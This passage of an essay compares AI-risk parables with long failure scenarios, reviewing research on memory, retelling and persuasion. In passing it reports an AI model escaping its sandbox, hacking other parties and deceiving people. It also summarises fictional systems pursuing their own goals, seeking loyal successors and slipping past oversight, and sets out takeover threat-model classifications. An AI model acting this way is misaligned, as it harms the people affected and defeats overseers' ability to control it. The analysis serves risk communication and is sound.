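The last of these is the most useful for anyone publishing parables in a set. Participants read three stories, about a bar, a restaurant and a café. The bar story described the bar's interior and had the same wording in both versions of the experiment. In the first version, the restaurant story was about food and the café story about service, and 47% of participants recalled the bar story correctly the next day. In the second, all three stories were about interiors, and 37% did. The bar story's effect on beliefs the next day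 was 4.4 points in the first version and 1.3 in the second.

Even with three different topics, the bar story lost about three quarters of its effect in a day (from 18.7 points to 4.4), as fast as a statistic fades in the main experiment. A likely reason is that bars, restaurants and cafés are easy to mix up. In a separate experiment, people forgot more about a restaurant when the other two products were also restaurants than when they were a bicycle and a video game. So the 32% figure describes how much a story fades when readers have few similar stories to confuse it with, and writers can't assume it applies to stories in general.

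None of these experiments involved AI, so applying their lessons to scenarios is inference. Mark Xu's tales seem prone to this kind of interference. Nearly all are about powerful AI systems, most end in disaster, and several share a cast of companies or countries. A week later, a reader may well remember that there were nine ways for things to go wrong but be able to describe only two. Publishing the tales weeks apart might help, and so would giving each its own setting and an object unlike any in the others. Readers have a good chance of remembering "Mayan Calendar" because its date is so odd.

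Similar names can also make events in a long story harder to remember. *AI 2027* names its systems Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. The numbering is realistic and easy to follow while reading, but readers may later mix up which system did what. If the warning depends on which system betrays the company, giving that system a more distinctive name could help.

Graeber and colleagues report in the published article that people recall a story better when its content resembles whatever prompts the memory, which is a reason not to make every story as strange as possible. For an AI scenario, the prompt will probably be news about an AI company. Few other memories would interfere with a parable about an innkeeper, but the news may never bring it to mind. Setting every parable in an AI company would solve that problem, but the parables would then interfere with one another. This is another reason, besides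 the research on transfer, to pair an everyday story with one set in an AI company.

### Influence that remains after a correction

A story can also keep influencing readers after they learn that it doesn't apply. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to judge imaginary companies. For each company, participants saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad, sometimes with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's leaders. They knew there was an even chance that the verdict was about a different company.

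Once participants learned that the verdict was about another company, they should have gone back to an estimate of 50%. Instead, their estimates stayed off by an average of 1.3 points in the direction of the verdict when they had read only the verdict, and by 4.2 points when it came with a story. This gap persisted when people had to confirm that they had read the correction, and even when they knew before reading the story that it was about another company. In a further experiment, people also felt more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant bare verdict.

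Musolff and colleagues then replaced the praise and blame in the stories with neutral details, such as that a company made software, had offices in several locations and charged clients on a recurring basis. The extra effect with these neutral stories was 0.87 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They conclude that the effect comes from a story's persuasive content.

They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than "the effect vanished" suggests. The confidence interval for neutral stories runs from −0.67 to 2.41 points, and its upper end equals the estimate for ordinary written stories in the main experiment. The two estimates differ by about 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1, so chance could easily produce the difference.

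This result may not apply to scenarios for two more reasons. The "stories" were an analyst's opinions, with no plot and hardly any events. Participants also answered within a few minutes of reading, so the experiment shows that people fail to discount a story fully, but not that the effect lasts for weeks.

Still, a story that ends in human extinction is far from neutral, so its writer should expect some of its influence to remain even if a step in it turns out to be wrong. Some readers will go on worrying for a reason that no longer holds. This makes checking the core claim before publication more valuable than any later correction.

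### What survives retelling

Many people will know a popular scenario only from someone else's account. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this kind of retelling in *Remembering* (1932) with a method called serial reproduction. One person read a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and wrote it out from memory. The next person read that version and did the same, and so on. The tale got shorter, its odder details dropped out, and people replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones, such as canoes with boats.

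*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how news about the risks of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, spread through chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate as people passed them on. People conveyed their sense of how dangerous the chemical was better than they conveyed the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already believed.

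Hedges also tend to get lost when people repeat what they heard. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) had people listen to economic forecasts and pass them on in voice messages. Other participants then heard either the original or the retelling. The researchers estimate that the retellings lost more than twice as much of the information about a forecast's reliability as of the forecast itself. People who heard the retellings gave reliable and unreliable forecasts similar weight. The researchers found that reliability came to mind less often as people spoke, and that speakers didn't leave it out because they thought it unimportant or hard to convey. The study tested only one retelling, so a long chain might lose more.

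If a detailed failure story has 40 plot points and each has an 80% chance of surviving any one retelling, about 32 will be left after one retelling, 20 after three and 4 after ten. Real retellers surely drop more than that the first time, because 32 plot points are too many for a conversation. They are likely to keep the ending, the villain and anything that fits a story they already know, and to lose the probability, the alternative ending and the dull step that makes the plot work. Someone retelling *AI 2027* could easily say it predicts that AI will kill everyone in 2027, when in the story that happens in 2030 and in only one of two endings.

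A parable has fewer details to forget than a detailed failure story, but forgetting one can matter more. If someone retelling the innkeeper story forgets that the girl knew what he wanted, the story loses its moral. Retelling may also have helped turn the paperclip maximiser into a genie tale, since people already knew many of those.

A writer can prepare for retelling by deciding which three or four sentences readers should repeat, then checking that they include the core claim. In a long story, those sentences need to appear together somewhere, because a reader who has to piece them together from forty scenes will come away with something else. Any hedge that must survive retelling should be part of an event. A listener can infer from "The committee votes 6–4 to carry on" that things could have gone differently, and the vote is harder to leave out than a disclaimer in the introduction.

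### Has anyone compared short stories with long ones?

The experiments in this section made the following comparisons:

| Study | What people read or heard | When they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mar and colleagues | stories or essays | mostly straight away |
| Clinton and colleagues | stories or essays | during or after reading |
| Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann | a one-paragraph story or a statistic | straight away and a day later |
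| Musolff and colleagues | a verdict with or without a one-paragraph story | within minutes |
| Bartlett | one short tale, retold along a chain | at each retelling |
| Moussaïd and colleagues | information about a chemical, retold along a chain | at each retelling |
| Graeber, Noy and Roth | an original forecast or a retelling | after listening |

None of these studies compared short stories with long ones. Mar and colleagues recorded seven features of the experiments they pooled, but length was not one of them. The economists' stories were about as long as a parable, so their results apply more naturally to parables, but that isn't evidence that longer stories do worse.

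The closest comparison of long and short versions used textbooks. In *A Comparison of Texts and Their Summaries* (1980), the psychologists Lynne Reder and John Anderson had some students read chapters and others read summaries about a fifth as long. The summary readers remembered the main points better, even months later. If the same holds for scenarios, a writer who mainly wants readers to remember the core claim should keep the story short.

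Cutting details may not make a story easier to remember, even if it does for a textbook. A textbook's details are often separate examples, so a reader can forget one and still recall the others. In a well-made story each event causes the next, so remembering that an AI model was stolen may help a reader remember the arms race that followed. Cutting the theft would then make the story's main point harder to recall. Details that nothing else in the plot depends on don't help in this way, so they are the safest to cut.

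## Judging what will change readers' views

A reader can remember a scenario perfectly and still not believe it. Persuasion researchers therefore ask what people believe after a message, how worried they are, which policies they support and what they do. A message can change one of these without changing the others, so the claim that stories persuade means little unless we know which of them changed and what the story was compared with.

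Here too, most experimenters compare a story with an argument, statistics or nothing, rather than a parable with a detailed failure story. Their results still help a writer because they point to features that change minds, some of which fit more easily into one format than the other.

### Why absorbed readers may argue less

The best-known explanation of why stories persuade is transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* describes it as a combination of attention, mental pictures and strong feelings, especially empathy for the characters. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock built a questionnaire to measure it and found that highly absorbed readers were more likely to adopt a story's values.

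People who notice that someone is trying to persuade them usually resist by thinking of counterarguments. In theory, readers absorbed in a story do this less because they are following the plot. *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos* adds that a story can feel like real experience and stir strong emotions, but that some experiments have found no effect or the opposite effect.

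On this theory, a long story should be more persuasive than a parable because it has room for characters readers can care about, and few people could lose themselves in one of Xu's 100-word tales. But a parable might avoid counterarguments in a different way, because someone reading about an innkeeper may not notice at first that the story makes a claim about AI they could dispute. Both ideas are guesses. If either is right, it poses a problem for an honest writer, since a reader who has stopped arguing has probably stopped checking the steps too.

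Absorption also seems to explain only a little of what stories do. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure. About half had measured how absorbed people became ("transportation"). On a standardised scale, a story raised absorption by 0.21, and each one-unit rise in absorption raised persuasion by 0.05. Absorption therefore added about 0.01 (0.21 × 0.05) to persuasion, while everything else about the story added 0.13. After a delay, the effect through absorption could not be distinguished from zero. With so few studies, these estimates may well understate the role of absorption, but they give a writer little reason to add 5,000 words just to absorb readers.

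### How much a story adds

*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, published between 1997 and 2023. The clearest effects appear when a story is compared with no message or an unrelated one, which is a weak test. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that exposure to a story correlated with beliefs that matched it (0.17), and likewise with attitudes (0.19), intentions (0.17) and behaviour (0.23). In two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.19 is a gap of about 0.39 standard deviations.

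A scenario writer usually faces a harder choice, between telling a story and giving the same information another way. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) examined both comparisons in 77 radio, television and film experiments with 24,380 people. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies of health messages.

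| Pooled by | The story competed with | Advantage of the story (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | no message or an unrelated one | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | the same information without a story | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 |
| Oschatz and Marker | a non-narrative message, tested straight away | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| Oschatz and Marker | a non-narrative message, tested 1 to 180 days later | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
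| Oschatz and Marker, beliefs only | a non-narrative message, tested straight away | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | a non-narrative message | 0.13 | significant, interval not given |

In the first two rows, a story beats plain information by as much as it beats no message. That would mean plain information has no effect, which is hard to believe. More likely, the two figures differ in the evidence behind them. The 0.23 is based on only 14 comparisons, and its interval is so wide that the true advantage could be zero or twice as large.

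An advantage of 0.14 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got the story ends up more persuaded than about 56% of the people who got the brochure. The row on beliefs shows no clear advantage for stories, which is a bigger problem for scenario writers because they mostly want readers to accept that something could happen. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. Other researchers pooled 65 head-to-head comparisons of stories with statistics, involving 13,113 people, and found almost no difference overall (a correlation of 0.016).

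Most of this research comes from health campaigns, including all but two of Oschatz and Marker's studies. Someone convinced by a story about cancer screening can book an appointment. A reader of *AI 2027* first has to accept a long chain of unfamiliar events, and even then has no obvious action to take.

The medium may matter, but it is unclear how. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found effects for audio and video but no significant effect for print. In Oschatz and Marker's studies, print stories had the larger immediate advantage (0.23 against 0.08), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Rahmani and colleagues did not include print.

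Their effects were also smaller in field experiments (0.11) than in laboratory experiments (0.32), where participants sit through whatever the researcher gives them. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main strength of stories may be attracting people who would otherwise avoid the subject. None of their head-to-head experiments tested this by giving people the choice, but if they are right, both formats should benefit. Millions of people chose to read *AI 2027*, and a parable is so short that almost anyone will finish it.

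One hint about length comes from a study of environmental messages. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that longer messages changed behaviour more than shorter ones. Longer messages may also contain more facts or come from better-funded campaigns, and even a long leaflet about recycling is much shorter than a detailed failure story. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that shorter always works better.

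Stories can also fail to change readers' views at all. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that fiction about conspiracies did not persuade people of conspiracy theories. As the title suggests, people can enjoy a story and treat it as only a story. They may respond the same way to a parable with talking animals or a thriller about a rogue AI.

### Victims, extinction and dates

Experiments on AI itself seem to contradict each other because the researchers compared different things. Tabi Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about an AI harm: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but the versions about a single victim raised it more.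 Participants also found those versions more vivid, and in the researchers' analysis vividness accounted for the difference. The most effective story was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic about how compelling people find messages about catastrophe. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI, had 1,063 Americans judge 18 one-line messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came first, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last.

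Ward compared two ways of describing the same harm, whereas the Seismic Foundation compared different harms, so both results can be true. Describing a victim may make any AI danger more worrying, while Americans choosing between dangers still find threats to their jobs more compelling than human extinction.

The ranking also doesn't show how many of the 18 messages raised concern, if any, because it only compares them with each other. And a one-line message isn't a fair test of a parable. The mental health theme included a line in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, and it did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. But the line had no events or explanation, so we can learn little from it about how a story with both would do.

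Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth. That could be true of any story about rapid AI progress. They admit to applying psychological theories to AI without direct experimental evidence, and they didn't test this explanation in their messages. They also want people to sign petitions and contact politicians, a goal that many scenario writers don't share. Jobs poll better as a topic, but someone trying to explain inner misalignment can't switch to writing about them.

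Naming a date seems to matter less than writers might expect. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts together raised worry about job losses modestly, but only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. Support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed.

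The year in a scenario is usually an incidental detail, so this result is good news for writers who would rather give a vague or late date than a wrong one. But it may not apply to extinction, or still hold today. In early 2024, a warning about 2026 required people to imagine a great deal of progress in two years, some of which they have now seen.

### What an hour of warnings can do

To justify the work of writing it, a story should change readers' views more than a plain warning would, and plain warnings can already have some effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a "Doomsday" condition in which people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks. The 97 readers included in the analysis answered questions before and after reading.

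Readers' view of AI's effect on society became more negative. The evidence for this was overwhelming, with the answers about 147,000 times as likely if views had shifted as if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident in safety testing. They did not change their minds about how responsible users and developers are for harm, or about AI replacing workers. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their minds about people losing control of AI, which is the question closest to the core claim of most takeover stories.

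The change on safety testing is less certain than it looks because everyone answered different questions before and after reading, and harder questions in the second set could produce the same drop. The question about society was identical both times, but Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of people who had read something else.

Readers who come away from a story gloomier about AI in general may not have accepted, or even noticed, the mechanism it was about. Anyone testing a draft should therefore ask readers about the mechanism as well as about how worried they are.

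The main part of the same experiment compared texts that described AI in human terms, such as a model that "thinks", with versions that described a model's mechanisms. Among 718 readers, the wording made little or no difference to most answers. Avoiding phrases like "the AI wanted" therefore probably has little immediate effect on readers' views, though writers may have other good reasons to do it.

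In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

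| How much people had heard about the risk | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance, but the evidence for a difference between newcomers and people who already knew the subject is much stronger.

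The survey is weak evidence of how persuasive the case is. One of its two authors gave the talk. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and only about half of the 180 people there answered both surveys. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants. The event was also mostly argument, so the survey doesn't show that the story of Sable changed anyone's mind. The table is the useful part for scenario writers. A draft that leaves experienced colleagues unmoved might still change a newcomer's mind, so those colleagues are the wrong people to test it on if it is meant for newcomers.

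### Bringing the danger closer to readers' lives

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write about their own lives as if a policy risk had come true, which neither a parable nor a detailed failure story does. Their program asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening scene and suggests continuations while the person types. In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people, the person faced a 14-month wait for a medical appointment because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In an experiment on satellite security with 894 people, a cyberattack disrupted daily life.

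Some participants read a story written by experts instead, and others used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Ashkinaze and colleagues then measured how close the issue felt to participants' own lives and what they thought of the policy.

| Advantage of co-writing (standard deviations) | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
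| Closeness, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both issues feel closer by similar amounts, but it changed policy views much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. But they also switched from two policy questions to seven sliders between the experiments, to leave more room for change, so the topic may not fully explain the difference. Effects tended to be larger for people who knew less about the subject, as at Harvard.

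Subtracting one row of the same table from another gives a rough estimate of the expert stories' own effect. They beat irrelevant writing on closeness by 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellites, but on policy views the differences were −0.06 and 0.13. A finished story that everyone reads in the same form made a distant issue feel nearer but hardly changed what people wanted done about it. This is discouraging for anyone commissioning a scenario, because they will get a finished story. The comparison is a little unfair to the science funding story, though, because it was about a girl whose cancer was cured and so showed what research can do rather than the harm cuts would do.

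Closeness also explained more of the change in policy views than transportation did. In the researchers' model, the route through transportation alone contributed nothing. The researchers didn't assign people to feel close or distant, so something else could have caused both closeness and policy views. But the result agrees with Oschatz and Marker's tiny estimate and suggests that writers should worry less about gripping readers and more about whether the danger relates to anything in readers' lives.

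Neither format naturally connects AI risk to readers' own lives. A parable might be about an innkeeper, and *AI 2027* is about executives, presidents and spies. A long story can include a page about a nurse or a bank customer, as *A Friendly Face* briefly does when its protesters find that the AI controls their accounts. After a parable, the writer could ask readers which tool at their own workplace everybody trusts because it has always worked. Both are easy to try, although nobody has tested them on AI scenarios.

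### When facts persuade more than stories

The strongest evidence that stories don't always persuade better than detail comes from chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight instructions at random. One was to use storytelling, another was to concentrate on facts and evidence, and a basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible.

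The instruction to use facts moved people the most, by 10.6 percentage points towards the model's position, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. No other instruction, including storytelling, beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points. Each extra checkable claim a model made was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

This was a pattern across instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary the number of claims by itself. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found the same pattern in human persuaders, so it is less likely to be specific to chatbots.

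Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A writer who invents evidence therefore risks exposure for no clear benefit.

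Detailed failure stories contain far more detail than parables, but most of it is invented, so these results favour them less than they first seem to. Nobody can check that the fictional company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, whereas the computing power that went into GPT-4 is a matter of fact, even if estimates of it are uncertain. If dense evidence persuades readers, *AI 2027* benefits more from its footnotes and supplements than from story details such as an AI assistant ordering burritos, and a parable followed by a page of real evidence could benefit in the same way. Long stories can also confuse readers, who may believe all the numbers or none of them if they can't tell which are real.

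Hackenburg and colleagues also had people read a 200-word message. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive, so the message had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation. A 200-word text can therefore shift opinion, at least when it argues a case. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

### True incidents as a rival to both formats

A writer who wants to make catastrophe seem possible may not need to invent anything. The full extent of the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models and data, came to light in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other parties and engaged in deception.

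Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, one before the news arrived and one after. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they react as they listen. In late July, groups of conservative and liberal men and women heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering.

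Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no scores or numbers of participants. The script also changed in other ways. The August version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which participants received much better. Any of these changes could have helped. The result still makes sense, because listeners have to trust a company leader to accept the leader's warning, whereas an incident has already happened.

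A long-time LessWrong reader describes a similar experience in the forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. They had found one of Yudkowsky's essays intellectually convincing in 2022, but the risk didn't feel real to them, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* left them underwhelmed. It took a real event to make them feel the risk. This is one person who was already interested in the subject, but their experience shows how large the gap between agreeing and feeling can be.

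Ward's results seem to suggest the opposite, since the most effective story was hypothetical. But that story was about a nerve agent, which is a more frightening subject than biased facial recognition. Neither Ward's experiment nor Engagious can show whether invented stories work better or worse than true ones, because nobody gave one group a true account and another group an invented account of the same harm.

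An incident has limits that a scenario doesn't. The Hugging Face incident was not a catastrophe, and a sceptic can accept every word of the account and conclude that people caught the problem, so the system works. Somebody still has to explain what would be different next time for a catastrophe to happen, and that explanation is a scenario, whether it takes a paragraph or 10,000 words. Incidents also limit the writer to what has already gone wrong, which may leave out the most important dangers.

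True accounts have one advantage over famous stories, which is that many people haven't heard them. *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public* challenges anyone who knows about Hugging Face to ask five people around them how much they know about AI's growing abilities and risks. The Engagious groups suggest that those people would know little. A writer can therefore open with a true account and expect it to be new to many readers.

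The order that worked for Engagious was familiar problems, such as jobs and children, then the incident, then future dangers, and finally specific regulations. A scenario could use the two middle steps, the incident and future dangers. A parable could follow the incident and isolate the mechanism behind it, while a detailed failure story could start with the incident. Either way, the writer should get the incident exactly right, because readers will use it to judge everything that comes after.

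### *The Day After*

Advocates of long, realistic stories have a precedent in *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about people in Kansas and Missouri before, during and after a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public. They cite a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak of its effect on attitudes to nuclear war. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* lists research by the same pair among the evidence that stories persuade.

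The film is a problem for Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that messages about extinction don't mobilise people. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This explanation was made after the fact, but it is plausible and fits how the Engagious groups reacted to hearing about a real incident. If it is right, long stories about AI should become more persuasive as people see more AI systems misbehave.

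The precedent doesn't settle how long a story should be. Studies of a film like this compare watching it with not watching it, so they can't show whether a ten-minute version would have had as much effect. A national broadcast is also hard to study, because viewers choose to watch and everyone else still hears about it.

A writer can copy the point of view of *The Day After*, which follows a doctor, a farming family and a student, and keeps the generals and presidents mostly out of sight. Most detailed failure stories about AI instead follow the people who make the decisions.

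## Comparing scenarios as claims about the future

A story can change readers' minds and still be wrong about the future, so people who commission or judge scenarios often want to know which of two is more likely. That question is unfair to the longer one because, by the conjunction rule, each extra event can only lower a story's probability. *AI 2027* has hundreds of events, while Mark Xu's "Stealth Mode" has about half a dozen. "Stealth Mode" could therefore be more likely even if every forecaster thought *AI 2027* reflected a better understanding of AI.

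The remedy is to reduce each scenario to its core claim, state both claims at the same level of generality, and compare those.

### Reducing two scenarios to the same level

1. Replace names with kinds, so that OpenBrain becomes "an AI company".
2. Give both claims the same deadline.
3. Give both the same outcome, such as takeover or extinction.
4. Drop every step that the warning can do without.
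5. Check whether one claim contains the other.

"Stealth Mode" gives no date, and the darker ending of *AI 2027* has almost everyone killed in 2030, so a deadline of 2050 works for both. "Stealth Mode" then reduces to the claim that "by 2050, a company that uses its best AI in-house builds AI far more capable than people, and the company or its AI takes over the world." The darker ending of *AI 2027* reduces to the claim that "by 2050, a company that uses its best AI in-house builds AI far more capable than people, and that AI, which has goals nobody intended, takes over the world."

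The second claim includes the first. If a reader gives "Stealth Mode" a 20% probability and thinks the AI would be misaligned and in charge in half of those futures, the long story's probability is 10%. It is still less likely, but only because it also specifies who ends up in control. Incidental details such as the burritos no longer lower its probability. The reader can now ask a more useful question about how often an AI built this way would turn on its developers.

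Choosing how general to make the scenarios takes judgement. If both are reduced to "AI goes badly", they become equally likely and readers learn nothing from them. A good level is the most general one that still keeps the moral. The moral of "Stealth Mode" is about using AI in-house, so a version that leaves that out is too general.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a catastrophe at about this level. Carlsmith breaks it into six claims, each assuming the ones before it, with a deadline of 2070 and no invented companies. He put the chance that all six come true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. Those figures leave out any catastrophe in which one of the six claims is false, so they don't estimate the total risk from AI.

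### Sorting scenarios by type

Published classifications help show what a core claim has to specify. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) uses three main variables: how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues published a classification in 2022, alongside a *Threat Model Literature Review*, that sorts scenarios by technical cause and by the path to disaster. The cause is specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation. As *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines them, these are roughly outer and inner misalignment. The path is either a misaligned system seeking power or the interaction of many systems.

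| Scenario | Cause of misalignment | Speed | AI systems | Decisive step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stealth Mode" | not stated | fast | several generations in one company | the company hands its strategy to AI | the company takes over the world |
| "Mayan Calendar" | goal misgeneralisation, hidden by good behaviour | not stated, but the betrayal is sudden | many | all of them turn on people at once | the AIs kill the main character, and presumably everyone else |
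| "Memetic Warfare" | none | not stated | many, on opposing sides | persuasion tools beat the defences against them | permanent factions |
| *A Friendly Face* | goal misgeneralisation | slow | one assistant that everybody uses | managers launch it because nobody can prove it deceptive | the AI is about to get rid of humanity |
| *AI 2027*, darker ending | probably both | fast | many copies of one model, and a Chinese rival | the company catches Agent-4 and keeps using it | almost everyone dies |

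The decisive step in the last row is easy to miss among so many events. *StanislavKrym's Shortform* summarizes it: Agent-4 tries to make its successor loyal to itself, the humans catch it, and in this ending they find it innocent.

Xu's "Memetic Warfare" falls outside the classifications. Clarke and Martin define takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions, but in Xu's tale people make those decisions poorly themselves. Sorting scenarios only by the cause of misalignment leaves out disasters that obedient AI makes possible.

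### Which safeguard has to fail

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive. They start with a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In any future where we survive, at least one premise is false. They identify four kinds of survival story, two for each premise. The table compares these with the long story and some of Xu's tales.

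| Survival story | Premise that fails | How *AI 2027* rules it out | A tale about the same failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science proves too hard | AI becomes extremely powerful | AI speeds up AI research | "Steeper Curve" |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | the race with China | "Arms Race" |
| Alignment: the AI's goals keep it from destroying us | powerful AI destroys humanity | Agent-4 has its own goals | "Mayan Calendar" |
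| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | powerful AI destroys humanity | people detect Agent-4 but don't disable it | "One Billion Year Plan" |

A detailed failure story has to explain how all four safeguards fail, while a parable usually explains how one fails and takes the rest for granted. Comparing "Arms Race" with the whole of *AI 2027* therefore means comparing a claim about treaties with a claim about treaties, science, training and monitoring. It is fairer to compare them one safeguard at a time and ask which text better explains why governments fail to stop the race.

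Cappelen and colleagues think their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how we survive instead of calling each disaster speculative. It is reasonable to ask both sides for a story, but sceptics need only one of the four safeguards to hold, so four doubtful survival stories can together give humanity a good chance of survival. If each safeguard has a 30% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, humanity survives with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The remaining 24% is still an enormous risk, which is closer to Cappelen and colleagues' point. To reduce it to 0.01%, an optimist would need to give each safeguard a 90% chance of holding after the earlier ones have failed, even though the same flaw might well defeat two of them.

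The method also depends on what counts as surviving. Here, humanity fails to survive if, over a few thousand years, it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct, or people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. AI systems merely having political control does not count as failing to survive, so a reader could classify Xu's "Totalitarian Lock-In", in which one state conquers all the others with its AI, as survival.

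### What a "closest match" percentage means

Another way to compare scenarios of different lengths is to ask which will be closest to what happens. One will always be closest, but it can still be far from the truth. For example, either "Mayan Calendar" or *AI 2027* has to match 2030 better than the other, even if neither resembles that year.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 forecasters with outstanding records and 1,400 members of the public. The institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely solves difficult research problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario is in between. The experts'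 average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, originally reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress.

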